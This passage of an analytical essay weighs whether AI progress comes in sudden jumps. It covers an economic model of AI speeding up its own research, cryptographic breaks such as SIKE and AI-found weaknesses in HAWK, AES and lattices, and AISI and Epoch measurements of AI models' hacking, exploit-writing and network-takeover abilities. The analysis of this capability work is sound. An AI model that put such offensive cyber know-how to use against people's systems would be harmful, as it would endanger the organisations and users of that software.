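Christiano's argument from precursors assumes that a slightly worse version of a technology is almost as useful. That was false for the first flight across the Atlantic, because an aeroplane that could fly only half the distance did nothing to speed up the crossing. But it still gave close observers a precursor to measure. So the argument can be wrong about effects and still be right about warning, as long as the weaker versions are public. When a company uses a new model internally for months before releasing it, everyone outside the company loses that warning.

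Byrnes replies to the argument from gradual improvement that progress will be slow only if some obstacle allows impressive early systems but blocks greatly superhuman ones. He can't see what that obstacle would be for brain-like AI. For language models, compute has plainly been one. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that even the transformer took years of growing training runs to reach its full effect. A method that used existing chips well from the start would not face that delay.

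The disagreement is therefore largely about overhang and how much engineering a new method would still need. The record of the past few years favours Hanson and Christiano on how language models improve, but it is much weaker evidence about a method that would make most of today's hardware and engineering experience unnecessary.

### AI that speeds up AI research

A third route to a jump is for AI progress to accelerate because AI does more of the research. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine cleverer than any person could design still better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) stresses that this cycle can run through people, AI agents, automated tests and data centres, and doesn't require one program to rewrite its own code. Each round of improvements has to add to the capacity for the next. A rise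 in the share of code written by AI is not enough to show that this is happening.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, published in September 2026 by Tom Cunningham of METR and eight coauthors, calculates how strong the cycle would have to be. Cunningham and colleagues ask when progress would keep accelerating even if the number of researchers and the supply of chips stayed fixed. Their condition has three factors:

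return to research × effect of AI capability on research effort × effect of better algorithms on AI capability > 1

Each factor is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity for every 1 percent change in another. As algorithms improve, percentage growth slows if the product of the factors is below 1 and speeds up if it is above 1. The product can therefore rise smoothly and still switch growth from slowing to accelerating when it passes 1. Yudkowsky compared this to the moment when the chain reaction in the first nuclear reactor became self-sustaining.

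For the first factor, they assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both tripled each year, which gives ln(3) ÷ ln(3) = 1. The third factor is 6.5 on their scale, based on Epoch AI's index, where a tenfold increase in effective compute adds about 15 points. The middle factor must then exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index has to raise research effort by at least 15 percent.

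Nobody has measured that effect properly, so they make a rough estimate. Staff at Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. Between February 2025, when AI tools had no clearly positive effect on engineers' work, and the release of Claude Opus 4.8 in May 2026, Anthropic's models gained 16 points on the index. Spread evenly, the gain per point is:

4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09, or 9 percent

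Productivity would have had to rise about ninefold to reach 15 percent per point. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the cycle is not yet self-sustaining but is probably getting stronger.

The result is sensitive to the rate of algorithmic progress. If efficiency grows tenfold a year, in line with Epoch AI's best guess for all training, and the other figures stay the same, the first factor becomes ln(10) ÷ ln(3), or 2.1. The threshold then drops to about 7 percent a point, so 9 percent would pass it.

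But the 9 percent is probably much too high. It combines a survey about one model with the index score of another, and people are poor judges of their own productivity. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of 1.4- to 2-fold, and even a doubling over 16 points is only about 4 percent a point. Research also needs chips. If researchers' pay is a third of the cost, as one estimate suggests, and their work counts in that proportion, a real fourfold gain in their productivity would multiply total research effort by only 4^(1/3), or about 1.6, which is about 3 percent a point. On balance, the numbers suggest that AI progress was not yet feeding on itself in this way, though they are too imprecise to show how far away the threshold is.

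The 9 percent is also an average over fifteen months in which AI became much more useful for research, so the latest point may have been worth more than the first. Several developments from 2026 suggest this. In April, Mythos Preview made a better research decision than human researchers 64 percent of the time in Anthropic's comparison, up from 50 percent for the company's 2025 models. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute running AI coding tools had grown 100-fold in six months. That shows how much the company values these tools, but discoveries need not have increased by anything like as much. In developers' own tests, their models generally beat people who had 8 to 40 hours for an optimisation problem, but solved few complex debugging problems.

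There are also reasons to expect that acceleration would stall. AI may improve only part of the work. Suppose that training has two stages that use equal amounts of compute, and AI researchers make one of them 100 times cheaper:

new cost = 0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 100 = 0.505 of the old cost

Overall efficiency has not quite doubled, and further improvement in the same stage can never more than double it. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. It ends when the neglected stage accounts for most of the resources used or when the improved one nears its natural limit. A spurt lasting several months could still count as a jump for a defender who needs a long time to prepare.

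A shortage of chips could hold back capability even if AI produced excellent algorithms. They illustrate this with an extreme formula in which A stands for the quality of algorithms and T for training compute:

capability = min(A, T) × T

With T fixed at 100, improving A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000. Improving A further, to 1,000, adds nothing. But if the developer then doubles its compute to 200, capability quadruples to 40,000. The unused algorithmic improvements were also an overhang, and the new chips let the developer use some of them. Under this formula, a limit on compute delays the jump and may make it larger when the limit ends.

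Cunningham and colleagues think acceleration is more likely to begin in a narrow set of abilities than across the whole economy. Tasks with checkable answers again have the advantage, including the programming and mathematics that help AI research agents improve algorithms. The ability to find flaws in software could therefore grow very quickly while most businesses notice little change.

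## Cryptography's experience with algorithmic surprise

Cryptographers have planned for sudden algorithmic breaks for decades. Public-key cryptography lets strangers agree on a secret over an open line, or sign a document so that anyone can check the signature. *A quick post on Chen's algorithm* explains that it rests on mathematical problems that people believe to be hard. RSA, for example, relies on the difficulty of factoring. A computer can multiply two 1,024-bit prime numbers almost instantly, but nobody knows a practical way for an ordinary computer to recover them from the 2,048-bit product, and nobody has proved that this is impossible. If someone finds a way, existing computers can run it, and everything that relied on the problem loses its protection at once.

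### Discrete logarithms, 2013

Other systems rely on discrete logarithms. Someone picks a secret number x and publishes gˣ, calculated in a finite number system where results wrap around like the hours on a clock. Computing gˣ is quick, but recovering x from it should be slow. In fields of small characteristic, the "numbers" are polynomials whose coefficients come from a tiny set, such as 0 and 1. Computers handle these fields very efficiently, so designers had proposed them for some advanced encryption schemes. *Indiscreet logarithms in finite fields of small characteristic* (Granger, Kleinjung and Zumbrägel, 2016) describes progress on the problem before the breakthroughs as "essentially static for nearly thirty years".

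The usual attack finds the logarithms of small polynomials and then writes the target as a product of them, since logarithms turn products into sums. To get started, the attacker needs many equations linking the small polynomials. A random polynomial rarely splits into small factors, so the search for equations took most of the effort. In early 2013, the cryptographer Antoine Joux started instead from an expression that always splits completely. In a field with q elements:

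x^q − x = the product of (x − a) for every element a

Substituting different expressions for x gave Joux many equations with very little work. That June, *A quasi-polynomial algorithm for discrete logarithm in finite fields of small characteristic* (Barbulescu, Gaudry, Joux et al., 2013) added a method for rewriting a target in terms of polynomials of half its degree. Ten halvings reduce a polynomial of degree 1,000 to degree 1.

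Cryptographers describe the cost of such attacks with a formula:

L(α) = exp(c × (ln Q)^α × (ln ln Q)^(1 − α))

Q is the size of the field and c is a constant. When α is 1, the number of steps grows exponentially with the number of digits in Q, and when α is 0, it grows only as a power of the number of digits. Joux lowered α from 1/3 to just above 1/4. For a 4,096-bit field, with c set to 1 in both cases for simplicity, that cuts the work from about 2⁸¹ steps to 2⁵⁰, a factor of roughly three billion. The June algorithm takes a quasi-polynomial number of steps, n^O(log n) for a field of n bits, which is lower than L(α) for any α above zero once the field is large enough.

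Both 2013 algorithms relied on unproved assumptions. Kleinjung and Wesolowski (2019) fully proved the quasi-polynomial bound six years later in *Discrete logarithms in quasi-polynomial time in finite fields of fixed characteristic*, but an attacker could have used the algorithms without waiting for a proof. For a field with pⁿ elements, their bound is (pn)^(2 log₂ n + O(1)). When n is 1, this is just a power of p, which is no better than trying every answer, so the method did not break the ordinary prime fields used in much of the older internet encryption.

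### SIKE, 2022

SIKE was a candidate for post-quantum encryption, which runs on ordinary computers but should resist attack by quantum computers. Its underlying design dated from 2011. On July 5, 2022, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) advanced SIKE to the fourth round of a competition for new standards. Less than four weeks later, Castryck and Decru's *An Efficient Key Recovery Attack on SIDH* broke the smallest official version in about an hour on a single processor core. Computing's *Post-quantum cryptography candidate cracked in hours using simple CPU* identifies the chip as an Intel Xeon E5-2630v2, a server model already about nine years old.

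SIKE uses an enormous network of elliptic curves (a kind of equation), linked by maps called isogenies. Each party takes a secret walk through the network and publishes the curve where it ends. In the smallest version, one party's walk has 137 steps with three choices at each, which makes about 10⁶⁵ possible walks. According to a 2023 conference talk by Castryck and Decru, earlier attacks on ordinary computers needed a number of computational steps equal to about the fourth root of the system's main prime, or around 2¹⁰⁸ for a 434-bit prime.

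But the two parties also have to publish where their walks send certain points, so that they can arrive at the same shared secret. Castryck and Decru used a theorem that Ernst Kani published in 1997 to turn this extra information into a test. The attacker guesses the next step of the walk and glues two curves into a higher-dimensional object. After a further calculation, the object splits back into two curves only if the guess was right. Because the attacker can check each step separately, the attack needs a few hundred checks instead of 10⁶⁵.

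The theorem had been available throughout SIKE's eleven years. Specialists had some warning, because researchers had already broken variants with unbalanced parameters, but the official versions looked safe. Larger keys made little difference. Sutherland (2022), in *Castryck-Decru attack on SIKE SIDH*, reports attack times of about 2, 8 and 20 hours for the three larger versions.

### RSA and the shrinking quantum computer

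In 1994, Peter Shor found a way to factor numbers quickly on a quantum computer by looking for a repeating pattern. To factor 15, for example, the method can use the remainders left when powers of 7 are divided by 15. These run 7, 4, 13, 1 and then repeat, so the period is 4. Raising 7 to half the period gives 7² = 49. Its neighbors, 48 and 50, share the factors 3 and 5, respectively, with 15. An ordinary computer would take far too long to find the period for a 2,048-bit number, but a quantum computer can extract it from many powers at once.

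No existing quantum computer is nearly large enough. Qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, make frequent errors, so engineers have to combine many noisy ones into one reliable "logical" qubit. In *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours* (2019), Gidney and Ekerå estimated that factoring a 2048-bit RSA integer needed 20 million noisy qubits. The number of qubits multiplied by the running time was already about a hundred times lower for their design than for comparable earlier ones. Gidney's *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million noisy qubits* (2025) lowered the qubit estimate further under the same hardware assumptions.

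| | 2019 design | 2025 design |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy qubits | 20 million | under 1 million |
| Logical qubits | about 6,190 | 1,399 |
| Noisy qubits per logical qubit, overall | about 3,200 | under 715 |
| Toffoli gates (a costly basic operation) | about 2.6 billion | 6.5 billion |
| Running time | 8 hours | under a week |

The 2025 design calculates with small remainders, so it never holds the full-sized numbers at once, and it accepts a slightly inaccurate result. This cut the number of logical qubits 4.4-fold. More compact error correction shrank the machine by another factor of about 4.5. Its estimated size fell at least 20-fold in six years, with no improvement in the qubits themselves. Infosecurity Magazine's *Experts Urge Firms to Continue PQC Transition Amid Anthropic Rumors* mentions a paper of November 23, 2026, in which AI-assisted optimisation made the attack even more efficient.

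Someone who waits for a public demonstration will get little warning. According to Cloudflare's *State of the post-quantum Internet in 2025* (2025), the largest number a quantum computer had honestly factored was 15. Yet even conservative estimates have RSA-2048 being broken less than three years after quantum computers first beat ordinary ones at factoring.

### Two false alarms

Most replacements for RSA rely on lattices, regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. A typical lattice problem is learning with errors, in which the attacker must find secret numbers from equations such as 3a + 5b ≈ 31, each slightly wrong. School algebra would solve the equations if they were exact, but with hundreds of unknowns, the errors grow during the algebra and hide the answer. NIST's 2024 standards ML-KEM, which sets up shared keys, and ML-DSA, which signs documents, both use versions of this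 problem.

On April 10, 2024, Chen claimed in *Quantum Algorithms for Lattice Problems* (2024) to have found a fast quantum algorithm for some versions of learning with errors. Aaronson noted in *That IACR preprint* (2024) that the algorithm didn't quite break the main lattice systems but would be "an extremely big deal" if correct. On April 18, Chen announced that Step 9 contained a bug he did not know how to fix. Before the retraction, Schneier had written in *New Lattice Cryptanalytic Technique* (2024) that the result did not surprise him, because lattice systems had received far too little analysis. The retraction did not resolve that concern. Schneier pointed out in *Lattice-Based Cryptosystems and Quantum Cryptanalysis* that researchers had spent decades attacking lattices with ordinary computers and had put much less effort into quantum attacks.

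It happened again in August 2026, when Daniel Simon of Amazon Web Services posted a draft quantum algorithm for the dihedral coset problem, which is closely related to lattices. *Is Some Lattice-Based Post-Quantum Cryptography Broken?* (fprox, 2026) reported on August 15 that Simon's draft seemed to have critical errors. Simon posted a revised version in October, but other researchers' published result against his method still stood.

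During those eight days in 2024, a security officer could not have known whether Chen was right. Removing lattice encryption in response would have meant going back to systems that Shor's algorithm is known to break. It made more sense to keep using both kinds of encryption together until experts had checked the proof.

### What AI systems found in 2026

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported two main results on July 28, both found largely by Claude Mythos Preview. One was an attack on HAWK, a lattice signature scheme in a later NIST competition that had survived two years of expert review. Guided by a researcher who was not an expert in lattices, the model took about 60 hours and roughly $100,000 to find a hidden symmetry in HAWK's lattice that halves the scheme's effective key size. For HAWK-256, the expected work to find the key fell about 67-million-fold,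 from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸. But The Hacker News (2026) explains that HAWK-256 is only a practice target and that the proposed sizes remain impractical to attack.

The other result concerned AES, the most widely used cipher for encrypting data with a shared key. The model made the best attack on a weakened version, with 7 of the usual 10 rounds of scrambling, 200 to 800 times faster. The attack still needs about 2¹⁰⁵ messages chosen by the attacker, so it has no practical use. The model took a week to find it, and two researchers took nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. If AI systems produce many such claims, there may not be enough experts to distinguish real breaks, like the one that defeated SIKE, from false alarms.

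On November 30, Anthropic published four papers on lattices, based on work by an unreleased Claude model. One contains a quantum algorithm for some structured lattices, whose repeating pattern allows smaller keys. IT-Administrator's *Anthropic rüttelt an Post-Quanten-Kryptografie* reports the assessment of the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of independent cryptographers. The attack runs in quasi-polynomial time, but even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would not come close to breaking the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Its advantage appears as the lattice's individual blocks grow, whereas both standards increase security by adding more blocks of a fixed size. In NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026), one reviewer said the attack was still a surprise "as a theoretical matter". Anthropic said in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's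 *Anthropic Says It Found A Theoretical Way To Crack Encryption* (2026) that the result lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices, while the other three papers raised its confidence in unstructured ones.

More than one company was involved in this work. The main result of *A Quasipolynomial Quantum Algorithm for the Vector Dihedral Coset Problem* (2026) came from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a conversation with the paper's author. The algorithm does not break standard learning with errors, because it needs more quantum samples than the known conversions can supply.

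None of these published results breaks encryption in use, but stronger ones may remain secret. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reports that on December 2 the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged faster upgrades and described discoveries by AI companies, together with possible advances in quantum computing, as a "significant threat". A joint statement by the NSA and two other government offices the same day said that recent AI advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat". The commentator thezvi, in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, claims that unpublished findings at both OpenAI and Anthropic, separate from the lattice papers, prompted the warnings. He also notes that Google and Mozilla announced a move away from P-256, a widely used elliptic curve, on December 3. Outsiders can't judge how serious the unpublished findings are without seeing them.

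### Margins, hybrids, diversity and agility

The simplest defence is a security margin, which means choosing keys so long that nobody could come close to carrying out the best known attack. Longer keys slow the system down and make messages larger. HAWK would need keys twice as long to recover its claimed strength, which would remove much of its appeal. A margin works well against an attack that is faster by a fixed factor, but it fails when the number of steps in the new attack grows much more slowly with key length. Suppose the best attack takes 2¹²⁸ steps at 1,024 bits and its exponent is proportional to key length. Doubling the key length then raises the number of steps to 2²⁵⁶. If someone finds an attack that takes n^(log₂ n) steps for an n-bit key, it needs 2¹⁰⁰ steps at 1,024 bits and only 2¹²¹ at 2,048. SIKE's margin was even less useful, since even its strongest version was broken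 in about 20 hours.

Hybrid encryption runs two methods and mixes their results into one key, for example:

final key = hash(secret from method A, secret from method B)

When two key-exchange methods are used together, a hash function scrambles their secrets so thoroughly that knowing only one doesn't help, so an attacker has to break both methods. NIST compares this to two padlocks on one door, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST IR 8547 sets the timeline for retiring RSA*. Using both methods takes more computing power and more complicated software, but the extra data can be small. *Prepping for post-quantum* (Patton and Schwabe, 2025) gives 2,272 bytes for an ML-KEM key exchange and 64 for a common elliptic-curve one. Together they take 2,336 bytes, about 3 percent more than ML-KEM alone.

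If Chen's algorithm had been correct and had extended to ML-KEM, such a hybrid would still have protected users until someone built a large quantum computer. That computer would break the elliptic-curve method and leave only the lattice one. If each method has a 5 percent chance of breaking, the chance that both break is 0.25 percent only if the breaks are independent, and an AI system that is very good at mathematics might find flaws in both.

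Diversity of assumptions means standardising methods that rest on different kinds of mathematics. This matters because three of the first four algorithms NIST selected rely on lattices, as *A Hybrid Post-Quantum Encryption Architecture with Self-Hosted Key Management* (2026) notes. In 2025, NIST chose HQC, which relies on error-correcting codes, as a backup for ML-KEM. It has also standardised SLH-DSA, a signature scheme built from hash functions. Biometric Update's *Anthropic's findings leave digital identity's post-quantum transition on track* lists SLH-DSA as unaffected by the November attack. SLH-DSA's smallest signatures take 7,856 bytes, compared with 2,420 for ML-DSA. Every additional method also needs its own software, testing and expert scrutiny, and a backup that few people have studied may be the weaker choice. Diversity does not protect against programming errors or a discovery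 that makes a very wide class of problems easy.

Cryptographic agility is the ability to replace an algorithm without rebuilding the system around it. An organisation first has to find every place where it uses cryptography, which can be difficult because many applications and devices come with their own copy. MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* lists what the NSA wants from equipment, including spare memory and processing power for algorithms that may not exist yet. Buyers pay for that capacity years before they use it, if they ever do. The code that a chip uses to check its software updates needs particular care, because the owner may never be able to change it.

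Agility helps only after somebody has disclosed the break, and only if a secure replacement exists. It can't protect messages that an adversary has already recorded, whereas a hybrid scheme can if its other algorithm remains unbroken.

### Mosca's inequality

Spies can store encrypted data today and read it when they have a quantum computer, a tactic known as "harvest now, decrypt later". The cryptographer Michele Mosca proposed a simple test for whether an organisation is changing its encryption soon enough, which NESO, Britain's energy system operator, includes among the widely used ways to assess quantum risk:

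secrecy lifetime + migration time < time until the break

Suppose medical records must stay secret for 10 years, a hospital needs 7 years to replace its encryption, and a quantum computer will be able to break the old system 15 years from now. The last records encrypted with the old system must stay secret until year 17, two years after it can be broken. All records encrypted between years 5 and 7 have some exposure, so the hospital would have to finish the replacement within 5 years to be safe.

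Nobody knows the true date. National Law Review's *Quantum Readiness Is a Boardroom Issue* reports that Google and others think it could come as early as 2029, and Mondaq's *Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026) gives a mainstream range of five to twenty years. If the hospital starts at the end of 2026 and finishes at the end of 2033, the test gives:

| Break at the end of | Time until the break | Result | Records at risk if someone copied them |
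|---|---|---|---|
| 2029 | 3 years | 14 years late | encrypted 2019–2033 |
| 2031 | 5 years | 12 years late | encrypted 2021–2033 |
| 2036 | 10 years | 7 years late | encrypted 2026–2033 |
| 2041 | 15 years | 2 years late | encrypted 2031–2033 |
| 2046 | 20 years | 3 years to spare | none |

The hospital fails the test for every date before the end of 2043. It can tell without a precise forecast that it should begin with its most sensitive records.

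The inequality is much less helpful for a break like SIKE's. Quantum hardware has to grow through visible stages, so planners can at least debate a range of dates. But someone could find a flaw next month that lets ordinary computers break the system, and the time until the break would then be close to zero. No migration is that fast, so only protection already in place, such as a hybrid, would help.

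### The deadlines in late 2026

NIST published its final plan for retiring vulnerable public-key methods on October 27, 2026. Help Net Security's *NIST starts the countdown to retire quantum-vulnerable encryption* (2026) explains that NIST will first "deprecate" these methods, meaning users may keep using them at their own risk, and then "disallow" them. Mondaq's *Preparing For Post-quantum Encryption* gives the European Union's dates, Infosecurity Magazine's *How Cybersecurity Vendors Are Preparing for the Post-Quantum Era* gives France's, and ITPro's *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC* gives Britain's.

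| Deadline | Who | What must happen | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2026 | EU member states | Begin the transition | Mondaq |
| January 2027 | US national security systems | New purchases meet the NSA's post-quantum rules | Mondaq |
| 2027 | France | The cybersecurity agency stops vetting products without post-quantum encryption | Infosecurity Magazine |
| 2028 | British organisations | Finish the inventory and first plan | ITPro |
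| 2030 | EU critical infrastructure | Complete the move | Mondaq |
| December 31, 2030 | US federal priority systems | Use post-quantum methods to set up keys | Help Net Security |
| 2031 | British organisations | Complete the highest-priority migrations | ITPro |
| December 31, 2031 | US federal priority systems | Use post-quantum signatures | Help Net Security |
| 2035 | US federal agencies and British organisations | Complete the migration | Help Net Security, ITPro |

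NIST will deprecate the old methods after 2030 and disallow them after 2035. This schedule seems ambitious given that NIST's past transitions took 10 to 20 years from standard to full use, which would mean 2034 to 2044 for the 2024 standards. Qryptonic (2025), a security vendor, cites a NIST figure of 23 years for replacing the cipher Triple DES with AES. The Vanguard USA cites an October report in which Congress's auditors found that agencies had not prepared adequately.

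Some systems can switch much faster. By late October 2025, most human web traffic through Cloudflare already used post-quantum encryption, because a few companies control the browsers and servers involved and can update them remotely. Hospital equipment and industrial controllers cannot be updated this way.

The November lattice attack did not change these dates. Delay would leave organisations on RSA and elliptic curves, which take far fewer quantum resources to break. The review group instead recommended that each application use the highest security level it can support, along with hybrid schemes and cryptographic agility.

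### How far the lesson carries to AI

Mallory Knodel writes in *How to Respond Not if but When* (2026) that cryptography "is designed around the possibility of its own obsolescence". Cryptographers write down which assumption protects a system and prepare a substitute before that assumption fails, and other security planners can do the same.

The substitution itself is harder to copy in AI security. ML-KEM has a published specification, a stated problem that an attacker must solve, and an estimate of the steps this would take. An engineer can therefore replace it with HQC and know what the new part is supposed to do. An AI model's trained refusal to help with an attack has no comparable specification, problem or estimate. The refusal depends on billions of parameters that also do other work, and nobody can say how many steps it takes to get around it. Adding another model as an extra safeguard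 may help less than it seems to, because two models trained on similar text can share a weakness.

Responding to an AI system that is good at finding software flaws also differs from replacing a broken algorithm. When SIKE was broken, everyone knew which algorithm to abandon. If a model can break into thousands of different programs, each program's maintainer has to write a patch for a different flaw.

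## The AI hacking capabilities of 2026 as a test case

Krishnan's surprise at Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 doesn't prove that the model was a jump, since his expectations could have been far behind a steady trend. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models, and Epoch AI both had measurements from before and after the model's release.

### AISI's time horizons

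AISI keeps a collection of self-contained hacking tasks, such as working out what a compiled program does or breaking into a website. It estimates how long a human expert would need for each task, using timed attempts for more than a third of them and expert guesses for the rest. From a model's success rates on these tasks, AISI calculates a time horizon. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* uses the 80 percent horizon, which is the task length, in expert time, at which a model is estimated to succeed 80 percent of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's was 16 minutes.

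AISI then fits an exponential curve to the best models of each period. Its estimate in November 2025 was a doubling every eight months, and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* gave the public the same figure that December. In February 2026, AISI arrived at 4.7 months in an internal estimate. The revision makes a big difference to a planner with a two-year lead time:

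growth in two years = 2^(24 ÷ doubling time in months)

The older figure gives 8-fold growth and the newer one about 34-fold. Then Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 landed well above both trends.

It is hard to say how far above the trend the models are, because the test had too few long tasks. The longest takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 solved five every time. Going from a 16-minute horizon to an eight-hour one requires log₂(480 ÷ 16), or about 4.9, doublings, which would take 23 months at the February rate. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview only about six months after releasing Sonnet 4.5.

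That comparison probably overstates the newer model's advantage. Sonnet 4.5 may have been below the trend line, and a perfect score on six tasks is weak evidence of an eight-hour horizon. If the six are a random sample of long hacking tasks, a model that solves only 61 percent of such tasks would still get all six right about one time in twenty.

AISI also limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes, so that it can compare new models with old ones. This limit lowers scores. Without it, GPT-5.5 also solved the sixth long task every time, and success rates were too high for AISI to calculate a horizon. The trend is based on few models, but the February estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months if any one of them is left out.

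AISI made a similar calculation from METR's measurements of general software work. The doubling time was 4.2 months without Mythos Preview and 4 months with it, so the model barely changed that trend. In May, AISI said it couldn't tell whether the two new models were an isolated break from the hacking trend or the start of a faster one.

### The simulated networks

Breaking into an organisation takes many steps, so AISI also tests models on "cyber ranges", simulated networks in which the attacker already has a foothold. One range, The Last Ones, is a corporate network with a 32-step route from initial reconnaissance to complete takeover, which AISI estimates would take a person about 20 hours. Another, Cooling Tower, is a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026).

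Anthropic gave AISI two versions, or checkpoints, of Mythos Preview. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* covers the first, and AISI reported on the second in May.

| Model | The Last Ones, completed runs | Cooling Tower, completed runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, first checkpoint | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
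| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

Progress looks less abrupt when measured by the average number of steps completed on The Last Ones. Opus 4.6 averaged 16 of the 32 steps, and the first Mythos checkpoint averaged 22. If all the steps were equally hard and a run ended at the first failure, those averages would imply that Opus 4.6 finished about 22 percent of its runs and Mythos Preview about 46 percent. Both finished fewer, which hints that a few steps late in the chain are harder than the rest, though ten runs are too few to be sure.

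The attempts are also too few to show much about the gap between the two checkpoints on this range. If both were equally good, a gap at least as wide as 3 against 6 would appear in more than a third of such comparisons. The Cooling Tower result makes a real improvement more likely, because the first checkpoint had got stuck in the office-computer part of that range. AISI concluded that ability can change noticeably between versions of one model, without a new release to alert anyone.

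Neither range had anyone defending it, and the models were not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded only that the first checkpoint could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access.

### Writing exploits

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen cyber benchmarks, including AISI's, into a single index. The best scores had followed a roughly straight line since early 2025. In April, Mythos Preview had a score that this trend would have reached about 7 months later (90 percent confidence interval 3 to 13 months). GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead of the trend (1 to 5 months).

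Most of these benchmarks measure exploit development. ExploitBench, for example, uses 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. The model gets a description of the flaw and tries to gain 16 increasingly powerful capabilities, from small ones up to running any code it likes. ExploitGym has 898 flaws from V8, the Linux operating system and other programs, and switches off the standard protections that make exploitation harder. ExploitGym estimates that only 60 to 70 percent of those flaws let an attacker run arbitrary code, so Epoch AI treats 65 percent as a perfect score.

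Much of the lead came from these two tests, along with AISI's ranges and a set of flawed financial contracts on the Ethereum blockchain. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both scored so close to the maximum on older benchmarks that those benchmarks could hardly show a large difference in ability. Anthropic's own tests are consistent with the index. Mythos Preview could often turn a flaw into control over what a program runs, even with very little information about the flaw, while earlier models rarely could.

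Scores on CyScenarioBench, which tests complete attacks from beginning to end, make it harder to attribute all this to the passage of time. Mythos Preview succeeded in 29.2 percent of the attacks, while Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic released the following month, succeeded in 16.6 percent.

### Finding flaws

Finding flaws is a separate skill. By June, when Epoch AI published its analysis, leading models had nearly maxed out every benchmark for finding flaws in source code, so Epoch AI looked instead at official vulnerability records from 21 notable organisations. Reports of flaws rated high or critical were 142 percent above their 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May.

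A rise that steep, starting in the month of the announcement, looks like the work of the new model. But Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in free use of its models to the partners in Project Glasswing, its restricted release, and OpenAI was funding a similar effort. The count depends on both:

reported flaws = money spent on searching × flaws found per dollar

May's figure is 3.62 times the baseline, but the spike can't show how much better Mythos Preview was at finding flaws than earlier models, because Epoch AI doesn't know how much spending on searches rose. If spending tripled, each dollar found about 20 percent more flaws than before. If it rose tenfold, each dollar found almost two-thirds fewer, though that wouldn't prove the model was worse, since searches find the easiest flaws first.

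The partners' reports are mostly enthusiastic. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said that the latest models, including OpenAI's, did the equivalent of a year's penetration testing in under three weeks. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, rated Mythos Preview as highly as elite human researchers, though Mozilla saw no entirely new kinds of flaw. Both companies got free access, so they aren't neutral.

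The best evidence on the other side comes from curl, a widely used data-transfer tool. Experts have audited its code unusually heavily, and its maintainers had reportedly run several AI scanners over it before Mythos Preview arrived. The new model found one low-severity vulnerability and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no sign that it was more advanced at finding problems than the earlier tools.

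Curl is a single program, chosen for being hard. A model that finds almost nothing in it might still find a lot in a hospital supplier's unaudited software. But the case does suggest that older AI tools had already found most of what Mythos Preview could have found in curl, which fits a gradual improvement in discovery better than a leap.

### How much of it was hype

The sceptics had other evidence besides curl. The security startup AISLE claimed that some small, freely available models could recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. GPT-5.5 also seemed about as capable as Mythos Preview. According to gentic.news, AISI's tests put GPT-5.5 at 71.4 percent on expert-level hacking tasks and Mythos Preview at 68.6 percent, though AISI had given Mythos Preview 73 percent in April. OpenAI nevertheless launched GPT-5.5, and no catastrophe followed. The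 Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose founders include Anthropic and OpenAI, discussed both models under the heading "Frontier AI Capabilities Remain on Trend".

AISLE's point about discovery is valid but limited. Recognising a flaw takes much less work than finding it in a large program, and a tool that recognises real flaws may also report many that don't exist. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, 10 of them flawed. A scanner that catches 9 of the 10 but wrongly flags 5 percent of the sound ones will produce about 500 false alarms. An expert who spends half an hour on each loses 250 hours. Mythos Preview can check whether a suspected flaw is real by building the exploit, and both Cloudflare and curl's maintainers remarked on how few false alarms it raised. Its practical advantage in discovery may therefore be mostly that it saves experts' time.

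How Mythos Preview compares with GPT-5.5 depends on which checkpoint was tested. Several of the early benchmark results came from a preliminary version that was very close to GPT-5.5. The version that Glasswing partners received on April 7 was much stronger at writing exploits, so for weeks people who had seen different results were in effect arguing about different versions. We also can't infer much from the absence of a catastrophe, because Anthropic had kept Mythos Preview away from the general public.

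The Forum's heading fits the measurements less well. It could fairly describe AI progress in general, or METR's software trend, but on exploit development even the low end of Epoch AI's interval is three months ahead. AISI, which had no product to sell, wrote of "recent jumps" from the two models that led its tests that spring when it compared them with freely downloadable models.

The sceptics' most durable objection was that none of AISI's hacking tests in the spring of 2026 included active defences. A model that succeeded in those tests might still fail against a defended network.

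### What can be said about the cause

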